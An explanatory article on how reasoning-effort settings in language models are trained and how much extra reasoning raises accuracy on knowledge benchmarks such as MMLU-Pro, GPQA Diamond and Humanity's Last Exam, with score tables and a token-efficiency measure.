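# Does more reasoning effort improve AI accuracy on knowledge questions, and where do the gains level off?

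## Reasoning models, effort levels and knowledge tests

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI made the idea popular with o1 in late 2024, and most new language models now work this way. Many have an effort setting that lets the user choose how much of this intermediate text the model writes. From lowest to highest, the levels are usually called none or minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though few models offer all of them.

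Generating more text takes longer and costs more, so users want to know how much it improves accuracy. The benefit is easy to see for a long calculation but less obvious for knowledge questions. Their answers depend mainly on facts the model learned in training, and a model cannot work out an arbitrary fact it never learned.

### Tokens, and computation at the time of asking

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce each token, the model runs one round of calculation over all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. A model that replies with a single letter has one round to work out its answer. If it first writes 500 tokens of working, it gets 500 more rounds, and each can use the text from earlier rounds, much as a person uses scratch paper.

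Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates before its final answer. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that models usually put a pair of tags around them so that an interface can hide them from the user. The tags don't make the model more capable. Providers usually bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as the visible answer. The number of tokens varies widely between models and is a poor guide to which model is more accurate. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard for graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used about 4,800 tokens and 58 seconds per question, while DeepSeek V4 used about 32,700 tokens and 15 minutes and got fewer questions right.

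Raschka distinguishes two ways to improve a model's results. Developers can use more computation in training, which produces a different model, or users can use more computation on each question without changing the model. The second approach is called inference scaling or test-time compute. One form of it is raising the effort level, and another is asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Effort settings still require some training, because the model has to learn how long to reason at levels such as "low" or "high".

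### One question answered three ways

An exam question might ask what share of a sample of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that doctors use to treat the thyroid, remains after 24 days: (A) one half, (B) one third, (C) one eighth, or (D) one sixteenth. The half-life of iodine-131 is about eight days, so the sample halves three times and the answer is C.

A model that has to give the letter immediately must answer in a single round of computation. It may well pick C, since its training text contained many similar questions. It may also pick B, which is an easy mistake once the number three comes up.

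With short reasoning, the model first writes that the half-life is about eight days, that 24 divided by 8 is 3, and that three halvings leave one eighth. This takes perhaps 40 tokens. The model is then unlikely to answer B by mistake, because the correct intermediate results come just before the answer.

With long reasoning, the model might write 600 tokens. It does the same sum, checks that it has not confused the isotope with iodine-123 (half-life 13 hours) or iodine-125 (about 60 days), and rules out the other options one at a time. It then answers C, so the extra 560 tokens have not improved the result.

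But suppose the model learned the half-life wrongly, as six days. That makes four halvings, so short reasoning leads to D. Long reasoning might correct the error if the model recalls that hospitals often store iodine-131 waste for about 80 days, or ten half-lives, and notices the conflict. It might just as easily repeat the calculation with the same wrong number. The multiple-choice format thus tests calculation and elimination as well as recall. To test recall alone, an examiner would ask for the half-life of iodine-131 without offering options.

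### The tests

Research on reasoning and knowledge often uses the same six tests. Their formats affect how to interpret a score, because 30% is only five points above chance on a test where guessing yields 25%, but 30 points above chance where guessing yields nothing.

| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | four options | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | mostly ten options | about 11% |
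| GPQA Diamond | 198 | four options | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | about a quarter with five or more options, the rest exact answers | under 5% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | short answer | near zero |
| FRAMES | 824 | short answer | near zero |

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) collects exam questions from 57 subjects across the sciences, the humanities and the professions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and the leading models of the following year barely improved on that. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, attributed this partly to errors in the test's answer keys and to its use of only three wrong options per question, which left room for shortcuts. They also noted that most models did better on MMLU when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first, because most of the questions depend on knowledge.

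For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, added harder science and engineering problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong options. On the new test, written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 19%. When they examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to computation errors. MMLU-Pro is therefore only partly a test of what a model knows. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in November 2025, has the highest score, 89.8%, on the *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company no longer includes the test in its main index.

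GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with web access, while people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%. These figures are for the full set, but leaderboards often print them beside results for the Diamond subset, which contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

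OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at xhigh effort has the best score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3%, which means it got about seven questions wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its index in September 2026 because the top models had saturated it, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

Testers disagree about what GPQA Diamond measures. Vals AI says its questions require understanding and reasoning instead of recall. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), a study of when reasoning tokens are worth their cost, classifies both it and MMLU-Pro as knowledge recall. One GPQA Diamond question is which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. A solver has to remember the uncertainty relation and Planck's constant, do one division to get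 just under a millionth of an electronvolt, and pick the only option above that. The facts are in any textbook, but the solver still has to choose the right ones and do the arithmetic, so neither label fits very well.

Humanity's Last Exam is harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gathered questions from nearly 1,000 experts and rejected any that the leading models of the time could answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Other questions test pure specialist knowledge, such as how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Early scores were very low (2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1), partly because the questions that models could answer had been removed. On the 2,158 questions that need no image, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last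 Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* is 55.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 64%. At max effort, both models score 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. The lower knowledge scores are consistent with effort helping less with facts a model does not have, though the two halves may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

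SimpleQA and FRAMES questions have no answer options. OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024, with brief factual questions that each have one undisputed answer. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so abstention (declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know") counts separately from a mistake. FRAMES, also from 2024, has questions that combine facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, such as how old a certain composer was when a certain bridge opened. FRAMES is designed for systems that can look things up. When researchers run it closed-book, without search or documents, the model has to recall each fact and then combine them.

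AA-Omniscience is a newer test of the same kind, with 3,000 open-answer questions. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and hallucination on it separately. Claude Opus 5.5 leads this test too, scoring 48 on an index that reflects both measures and is not a percentage of correct answers. In late 2026, models therefore still have much room to improve on tests of recall without answer options, but almost none on the older multiple-choice tests.

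### Scoring repeated attempts

Reasoning models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers therefore often ask each question several times, and they can combine the results in more than one way.

Suppose a model tries four questions three times each. It gets the first right on all three attempts, the second twice, the third once and the fourth never. Mean@3 is the average accuracy over all attempts, which here is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Pass@3 is the share of questions the model got right at least once, which is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A stricter measure counts only the questions it got right every time, which is 1 out of 4.

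A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how its answers are scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on groups of four closely related easy questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each solved at least one question in every group. On average, they got all four right in only 86% of groups.

Pass@k inflates scores especially on multiple-choice tests. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, but the chance of at least one correct guess in four attempts is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Mean@k is therefore the safer measure of accuracy at different effort levels. It is also the usual one, though its name varies. *VeRA* (2026) reports GPQA Diamond results as an average over five attempts, and Artificial Analysis uses "pass@1" to mean an average over however many attempts it ran. It ran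 only one for HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, so chance affects those scores more than it would affect an average over several runs.

### Three separate questions

Claims that "reasoning helps" often run together three things that need different evidence.

One question is whether reasoning beats no reasoning, which can be tested by switching a single model's reasoning on and off. On Vals AI's board, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 85.9% on GPQA Diamond with thinking and 79.6% without. The score without thinking may still reflect some reasoning, because the prompts ask every model to work step by step, and a model with its reasoning mode off can still do so in the visible answer. A true no-reasoning baseline would be a reply containing only the answer letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 6,300 tokens per question in either mode and scored five points higher with thinking off, so the switch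 seems to have changed where the model wrote its working more than how much it wrote.

Effort levels raise the separate question of whether more reasoning beats some reasoning. A model could gain a great deal from its first few hundred tokens of reasoning and nothing from the next ten thousand. Gains level off when more reasoning no longer produces an improvement that the test can detect. Results from other kinds of task are a poor guide to where that happens. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max on the main Artificial Analysis index, but three quarters of that index consists of office work, coding and scientific tasks. Wani and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to xhigh added 0.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

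The increase from 35 to 58 raised the cost per task about tenfold, from $0.98 to $10.04. Whether a gain is worth the price depends on the consequences of a wrong answer for the person asking, which accuracy scores don't measure. Wani and colleagues set their break-even at one percentage point of accuracy for each multiple of the tokens, so an answer five times as long must add five points to break even. They present this as a convention that users should adjust, and a hospital pharmacist would presumably choose a different threshold from someone writing a pub quiz.

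## How an effort setting changes the length of reasoning

When a user picks "low", the software usually adds a short instruction to the prompt. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the instruction is "Reasoning effort: low", and Raschka presumes that GPT-5.6 works similarly. Developers train the model to follow the instruction by penalizing token use, by showing it examples of the right length, or both.

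### Charging for tokens

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution, a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. To teach effort levels, developers put the level in the prompt and subtract a charge for length from the score:

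reward = correctness − (cost per token × tokens used)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty per token is large when the prompt asks for low effort and small when it asks for high effort.

Suppose a model gets 70% of some set of calculations right with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 80% right with 5,000. Let the charge be 0.05 per thousand tokens at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. The average rewards are then:

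| | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| High effort | 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |

During training, short answers receive a higher reward at low effort and long answers receive a higher reward at high effort, so the model learns to match its length to the effort setting. But suppose 5,000 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy on a plain recall question only from 70% to 71%. The short answer then receives the higher reward even at high effort, 0.69 versus 0.66. In principle, a model trained this way should keep its reasoning short wherever more reasoning does not help.

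DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its own version of the formula in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Effort is a number b from 1 to 100, which the system prompt states. The charge for an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens is

charge = k(b) × ℓ / L, where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here L is a reference length, k₀ is the penalty rate at the lowest effort level used in training (b_min), and τ sets how fast the rate falls as the effort level b rises. Raising b by τ divides the rate by about 2.7. The total penalty is capped, so tokens past a certain length add nothing to it. During training, DeepSeek compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort level, so short low-effort answers are never compared with long high-effort ones.

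An appendix explains the choice of an exponential. The reward is highest at the length where one more token raises the chance of a right answer by exactly as much as the length penalty lowers the reward. If the benefit of extra tokens fades exponentially as reasoning gets longer, the best length rises linearly with b, and the accuracy still to be gained shrinks in proportion to the penalty per token. Each increase of τ in b then adds the same number of tokens but removes about 63% of the remaining shortfall. This kind of training should therefore produce gains that flatten from level to level, even on a perfect test. DeepSeek calls the derivation a local approximation. Real lengths can differ from it, partly because the instruction may change how the model reasons as well as how long.

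Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a token budget instead of a per-token penalty. According to Raschka, a right answer to a simple checkable problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that exceeds its budget earns −1. Moonshot first trained a max-effort version with a generous budget, then tightened the budget to get high- and low-effort versions.

### Teaching by example

The other method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Developers pair the instruction "low" with examples of short reasoning and "high" with examples of long reasoning, and the model learns from these examples how long to reason at each setting.

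The short examples often come from another model. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA collected answers that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its low-effort mode. These answers made up 2% of more than seven million fine-tuning samples and covered mathematics, science questions and instruction following. NVIDIA also removed the reasoning from a random 3% of samples to teach the model to answer with reasoning switched off.

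Training examples for lower effort settings can also be made by shortening long reasoning. In *ThinkDial*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used complete solutions for the high mode and cut the reasoning to about half its length for medium and a quarter for low. They added a linking phrase after the shortened reasoning, had a model write a new final answer, and kept only the samples that were still coherent and correct. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a length penalty with a weight of 0 for high, 0.5 for medium and 1 for low.

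This shortened the model's marked reasoning, but the model kept reasoning in the visible answer, with phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me think". The team traced this to its own low-mode examples, where the cut had pushed reasoning into the answer, and added a penalty for such phrases. Counting only reasoning tokens can therefore exaggerate how much a low setting saves.

### Four published recipes

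Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, accepts any effort value from 0 up to but not including 1. During reinforcement learning, which included more than 30 million attempts, Thinking Machines varied the system message and the penalty per token from sample to sample. The company's developer guide, *Thinking effort*, suggests 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium, 0.9 for high and 0.99 for xhigh. A value of 0 discourages reasoning but does not prevent it.

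DeepSeek V4, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, has three modes: no thinking, high and max. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models for different modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). It then merged them through distillation, in which a single final model writes answers and is trained to bring its word-by-word probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Max mode also adds an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka points out that this instruction selects a behaviour that training had already created.

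NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has three trained modes: off, medium and regular. Raschka reports that NVIDIA introduced medium mode with examples from GPT-OSS-120B, then refined it with reinforcement learning in which about 2.5% of the prompts asked for medium effort. Users can also limit the number of reasoning tokens in medium and regular modes. To prepare the model for interruptions, NVIDIA cut some example reasoning at random points and kept the original answers. Training also limited the length of responses in regular mode. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a maximum of 48,000 tokens for the main reinforcement learning stage, which NVIDIA later raised to 64,000.

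Qwen3, from Alibaba, has the simplest control, an on/off switch. Its developers fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. When a user turns reasoning off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its answer. Qwen3 also accepts a token limit on its reasoning. Its developers never trained it on interrupted reasoning, but Raschka says the ability to handle it emerged after the mixed fine-tuning.

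Much of this training uses mathematics, science and code, because a program can check the answers. NVIDIA says in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that the effects of effort training spread to other tasks. The way a model reasons about a history question at high effort may therefore come largely from training on problems where long reasoning helps.

Developers have not published all the details of how they train effort levels. OpenAI has not explained its method for gpt-oss or GPT-5.6, though Raschka suspects that it combined fine-tuning examples with a length penalty. Thinking Machines has not released its reward formula or token penalties, or said whether its fine-tuning examples carried effort values. DeepSeek did not give the length penalties for V4, and for V4.1-Flash it gave the formula without the values of the constants. Without these details, an outsider who sees two effort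 levels of a model score the same cannot tell whether longer reasoning would not have helped or whether the penalty in training kept the model from reasoning longer.

### Levels, budgets, cut-offs and forced continuation

Studies of "more reasoning" vary its length in four ways, and often treat the results as interchangeable.

An effort level is a learned tendency toward shorter or longer reasoning, so at the same setting a model can write 300 tokens on an easy question and 5,000 on a hard one.

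An effort setting can be a requested number of tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that learned to follow prompts such as "Think for 4000 tokens before giving a response." Its reward was correctness minus a penalty that grew as the actual length moved further above or below the requested one. If the model is asked for 4000 tokens but reaches the answer after 200, it loses reward by stopping there, whereas stopping early always reduces an ordinary length penalty. On recall questions, a requested length could lead the model to pad its reasoning.

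An external cut-off doesn't rely on the model to end its own reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the software inserts the tag that closes the reasoning once the model reaches the limit, and the model has to continue from there. The cut may come slightly late. The software for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) looks for a line break and forces the closure if none appears within 500 tokens after the limit. That model often compensated for the cut by writing a longer final answer, but stopped doing this after NVIDIA trained it on truncated reasoning.

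Budget forcing lengthens a model's reasoning. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the closing tag and adds a word such as "Wait".

These differences limit how far the results of one kind of experiment apply to another. A model at low effort can keep its reasoning short from the first token. The same model at high effort, cut off after 1,000 tokens, may still be restating the problem or be halfway through the options, so a poor score after the cutoff does not show that low effort would do as badly with the same number of tokens. Likewise, if accuracy drops after a forced "Wait", the cause may be that the model had to continue past the point where it would normally stop. A model that had learned to reason for longer might not show the same drop.

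Many comparisons also change the effort setting and the token limit together. DeepSeek tested V4's three modes with context windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens, so the higher modes had different training as well as a larger context window. Thinking Machines warns that higher effort may need a larger output limit. A tester who raises the effort but not the limit may cut off some answers and wrongly conclude that longer reasoning made the model worse.

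### Tokens used at each level

DeepSeek measured the length of V4.1-Flash's responses at several effort values. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, a November 2026 study of training one model on another's output, includes reasoning lengths for a model with 27 billion parameters. The DeepSeek figures below are averages for the whole response, and those for the 27-billion-parameter model are medians for the reasoning alone.

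| Model | Task | Tokens at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 4,600 at effort 25; 11,400 at effort 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | MathArena Apex (harder mathematics) | 29,100 at effort 25; 86,100 at effort 100 |
| 27-billion-parameter model | programming problems | 20,000 at low; 16,000 at medium; 82,000 at xhigh |

The task can affect the length of reasoning more than the effort setting does. V4.1-Flash wrote over twice as much on the harder mathematics at effort 25 as it did on AIME at effort 100. The 27-billion-parameter model used more tokens at low effort than at medium. That may be chance, since both counts come from a pilot with 64 samples, but it is a reason not to assume that a lower setting always means shorter reasoning. A second model in the same study used a median of 27,400 tokens at medium, and at xhigh it did not finish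 reasoning within 64,000 tokens on any of ten trial problems.

DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash on eight reasoning and knowledge tests, including GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the short-answer factual test. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 made responses two to three times as long on every test. The model therefore reasons longer on recall questions at higher effort, although the worked example suggested that its reasoning should stay equally short at every level. Either reasoning helps recall more than the example assumed, or the model reasons longer on recall questions because it does so on other kinds of problem.

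None of these counts comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the labels are a poor guide to how their levels compare. "High" is the top setting in *ThinkDial*, where length is not penalized. In V4.1-Flash it is the middle of three presets, with an effort value of 75 out of 100, and "low" has a value of 50. In Inkling it is the default, one step below the top. NVIDIA trained the medium mode of Nemotron 3.5 Super on answers that another developer's model, Kimi K3, wrote at low effort. Nemotron's medium mode uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than its regular mode.

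Numerical scales are no easier to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, gives results at a reasoning effort of 512. Even the same model can behave differently under the same setting name. Thinking Machines notes that other providers' interfaces may assign different values to Inkling's presets. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which compares several models across their settings, keeps each developer's names and warns that their meanings depend on the model. A fairer comparison would match models by the number of tokens they use on the same questions, including any reasoning in the visible answer.

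## How accuracy changes from one effort level to the next

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, with about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). It published scores for both at low, medium and high effort on the same tests. The evidence on newer models is less complete because developers often publish only the result at the highest effort level.

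The table combines scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* and the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with changes between levels from Wani and colleagues. All scores are percentages, and "none" means reasoning was off. The last column shows how many times as many tokens a model used at its highest listed level as at the level before. These multiples are calculated from Wani and colleagues' efficiency figures, as explained below, so they cover only the models in that study.

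| Test | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max | Tokens, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | gpt-oss-20b | – | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | – | – | – |
| MMLU | gpt-oss-120b | – | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.0 | – | – | 86.4 | – | 86.2 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9 | – | – | 87.1 | – | 87.5 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81.4 | – | 85.9 | – | 87.4 | – | 5.9 times |
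| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | 89.5 | – | 89.8 | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-20b | – | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-120b | – | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | – | – | 87.4 | – | 88.1 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.9 | – | – | 89.1 | – | 90.1 | 2.7 times |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | – | high + 0.3 | – | 1.7 times |
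| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 96.3 | 96.1 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | gpt-oss-20b | – | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | gpt-oss-120b | – | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1 | – | – | 29.4 | – | 34.8 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.7 | – | – | 34.5 | – | 37.7 | 1.6 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | – | high + 1.3 | – | 1.7 times |
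| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | – | 58.7 | 59.1 | – |

The table gives only the change in GPT-5.5's score between effort levels because Wani and colleagues list those changes and not the scores themselves. Their token multiples for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Artificial Analysis' runs, while the V4 Pro scores in the table were reported by DeepSeek.

### gpt-oss at low, medium and high

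Both gpt-oss models improved at every step on all three tests, and on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam their gains had not levelled off by high effort. On GPQA Diamond, the larger model gained 6 points from low to medium and 7 more from medium to high, while the smaller one gained 9.2 and then 5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, both models gained more from medium to high than from low to medium.

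MMLU scores rose less. The larger model gained 4.1 points from low to high effort, split almost equally between the steps from low to medium and from medium to high. The smaller model gained 3.6 points in the first step and 1.3 in the second, which suggests that its gains were slowing after medium.

The slowdown is clearer in OpenAI's tests of MMLU in 14 other languages, which used professional translations. In every language, both models gained more from low to medium effort than from medium to high. The larger model's average rose by 5.2 points and then by 2.0. From low to high effort, it gained the most in Yoruba, its weakest language, improving by 12.7 points compared with 5.3 in Spanish. But it also had many more mistakes to correct in Yoruba, and in both languages it made about a quarter fewer mistakes at high effort than at low.

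In competition mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose substantially with effort. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the larger model scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high effort, and the smaller model scored 37.1%, 72.1% and 91.7%. OpenAI thinks the models are strong at mathematics because they can make good use of very long reasoning. The smaller model averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem.

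On AIME, a mathematics test, gpt-oss-20b at high effort beat gpt-oss-120b at medium by almost 12 points. On MMLU, the 20b model at high effort (85.3%) was still slightly behind the 120b model at low (85.9%). On GPQA Diamond, the 20b model's best score fell between the 120b model's scores at low and medium. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-related tests to its size. Raschka observes that a small model at high effort can sometimes match a larger one at low effort, but he bases this on Artificial Analysis results and warns that the curves depend on the benchmark. For knowledge questions, the gpt-oss scores suggest that raising a small model's effort is a poor substitute for using a larger model.

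Effort mattered even less in OpenAI's tests of health conversations, which have no single right answer. Between low and high effort, the larger model's HealthBench score rose from 53.0 to 57.6, and the smaller model's rose from 40.4 to 42.5. On the part of the test that several physicians had agreed on, the smaller model's score fell from 84.9 to 82.6.

OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of length adds about the same number of points. Its chart for GPQA Diamond plots accuracy against length on a scale from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, with each mark double the last. Accuracy can rise steadily from one effort level to the next even as the gain per extra token shrinks. If going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added six points, the next six would take another 4,000 tokens and the six after that another 8,000.

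### Newer models on the same tests

MMLU-Pro levels off earliest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only 0.3 points between low and high effort, so its accuracy had already leveled off at low effort. *Live AI model pricing & benchmarks*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 88.9% with reasoning off and 89.5% with it on. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI measured a gain of more than six points for the same model.

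DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro gained 3.4 and 4.2 points on MMLU-Pro when reasoning went from off to high. Going from high to max changed little, and Flash's score fell by 0.2 points. GPT-5.2 made three quarters of its total gain by medium, then gained another 1.5 points between medium and xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2* lists only the non-reasoning, medium and xhigh settings, so the model may have already made that last gain at high.

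Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises sharply with the first increase in effort and then levels off. Both DeepSeek V4 models gained 16.2 points from none to high, then only 0.7 (Flash) and 1.0 (Pro) from high to max. Small models can gain about as much from the first step. Turning on thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on graduate-level science questions from 41.7 to 55.9, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design.

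GPT-5.5 had leveled off by high, gaining only 0.3 points more at xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) covers all five of the model's effort levels, but Wani and colleagues report only the last step. GPT-6 Astra had leveled off by xhigh. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% there and 96.1% at max, a difference of less than one question in 198. Both models may have stopped improving at a lower level. DeepSeek V4 has no low or medium setting, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the 16-point gain would have come from brief reasoning.

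Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek V4 Pro improves from high to max effort. DeepSeek found a gain of 1.0 point on GPQA Diamond, while Wani and colleagues, drawing mainly on Artificial Analysis' runs, report a loss of 1.7. They suggest the model was overthinking, for example by introducing false alternatives after it had reached the right answer. But the gain is only about two questions and the loss about three, so chance or a different test setup could account for both. DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro at max also rose by more than that between reports, from 90.1% in the earlier one to 92.4% in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, perhaps because the company had updated the model. V4 Pro's accuracy had probably levelled off by high effort, and it is unknown whether max helps or hurts.

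Accuracy keeps rising with effort for longer on Humanity's Last Exam. V4 Flash gained 21.3 points from none to high and another 5.4 from high to max. V4 Pro gained 26.8 and 3.2 points over the same steps, and Wani and colleagues also found a 2.4-point gain at the last step. Neither model's accuracy had levelled off by max. GPT-5.5 gained 1.3 points from high to xhigh, over four times its gain on GPQA Diamond for a similar increase in tokens.

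Claude Fable 5.1 is the exception. It scores 58.7% at xhigh and 59.1% at max in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, so its accuracy had leveled off by xhigh at the latest.

Accuracy keeps rising with effort on Humanity's Last Exam partly because models have more room to improve there than on GPQA Diamond. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, at max effort, Claude Opus 5 scores 93.4% on GPQA Diamond and 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.1% and 44.5%. Humanity's Last Exam is also heavy on mathematics, so its continued gains may reflect better calculation more than better recall.

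Developers often report the effect of effort only as an average over many tests, which can hide these differences:

- *Exstill* reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from effort 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, for about 2.5 times the output tokens. That average mixes knowledge tests with competition mathematics.
- NVIDIA tested its models on the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, medium mode used about 2.5 times fewer tokens than regular mode and lost about 7% in accuracy. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the loss was about 9%.
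- Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives index scores of 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57 from low to max. Most of the gain comes by medium, but the model still picks up two points at max, the level that added nothing on GPQA Diamond.

Someone who chose a level for knowledge questions from averages like these would probably expect too much from the higher settings.

### The Token Economy Score

Wani and colleagues at Lenovo compared the value of reasoning across kinds of task. They used 151 runs, each of one model configuration on one test, covering 27 configurations from eight model families. Most scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis. The team also ran several Qwen and Gemma models itself and got similar accuracy.

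The seven tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench (programming), IFBench (following precise instructions) and CritPt (research-level physics). For each pair of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning baseline, they calculated a Token Economy Score, or TES:

TES = accuracy gain in percentage points ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

The token counts include both the reasoning and the visible answer. A model that gains ten points while using five times as many tokens has a TES of 2. Wani and colleagues call reasoning highly efficient when the TES is above 1, marginal when it is between 0 and 1, and wasteful or harmful when it is 0 or below.

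The baseline is normally a non-reasoning version from the same model family. Gemini models have no such version, so the team compared them with the best non-reasoning model from any developer. Those comparisons therefore also reflect other differences between the models. The team left one pair out of the averages because something had clearly gone wrong with it. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens on IFBench, while the reasoning version produced 48,000.

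AIME had the highest average TES, and LiveCodeBench and IFBench also averaged above 1. Humanity's Last Exam was slightly positive, while MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond had poor scores. Wani and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task predicts the value of reasoning better than its difficulty does. Reasoning is worthwhile when each step depends on the one before, as in a proof or a program. They argue that when the task is mainly to retrieve a fact, more thinking cannot reliably supply a fact the model lacks.

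They also compared effort levels within three models, over seven steps in all. Accuracy rose in five of those steps. It fell for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5.2 lost 0.5 points between medium and xhigh. TES fell at every step, even when accuracy rose, because token use grew faster than accuracy.

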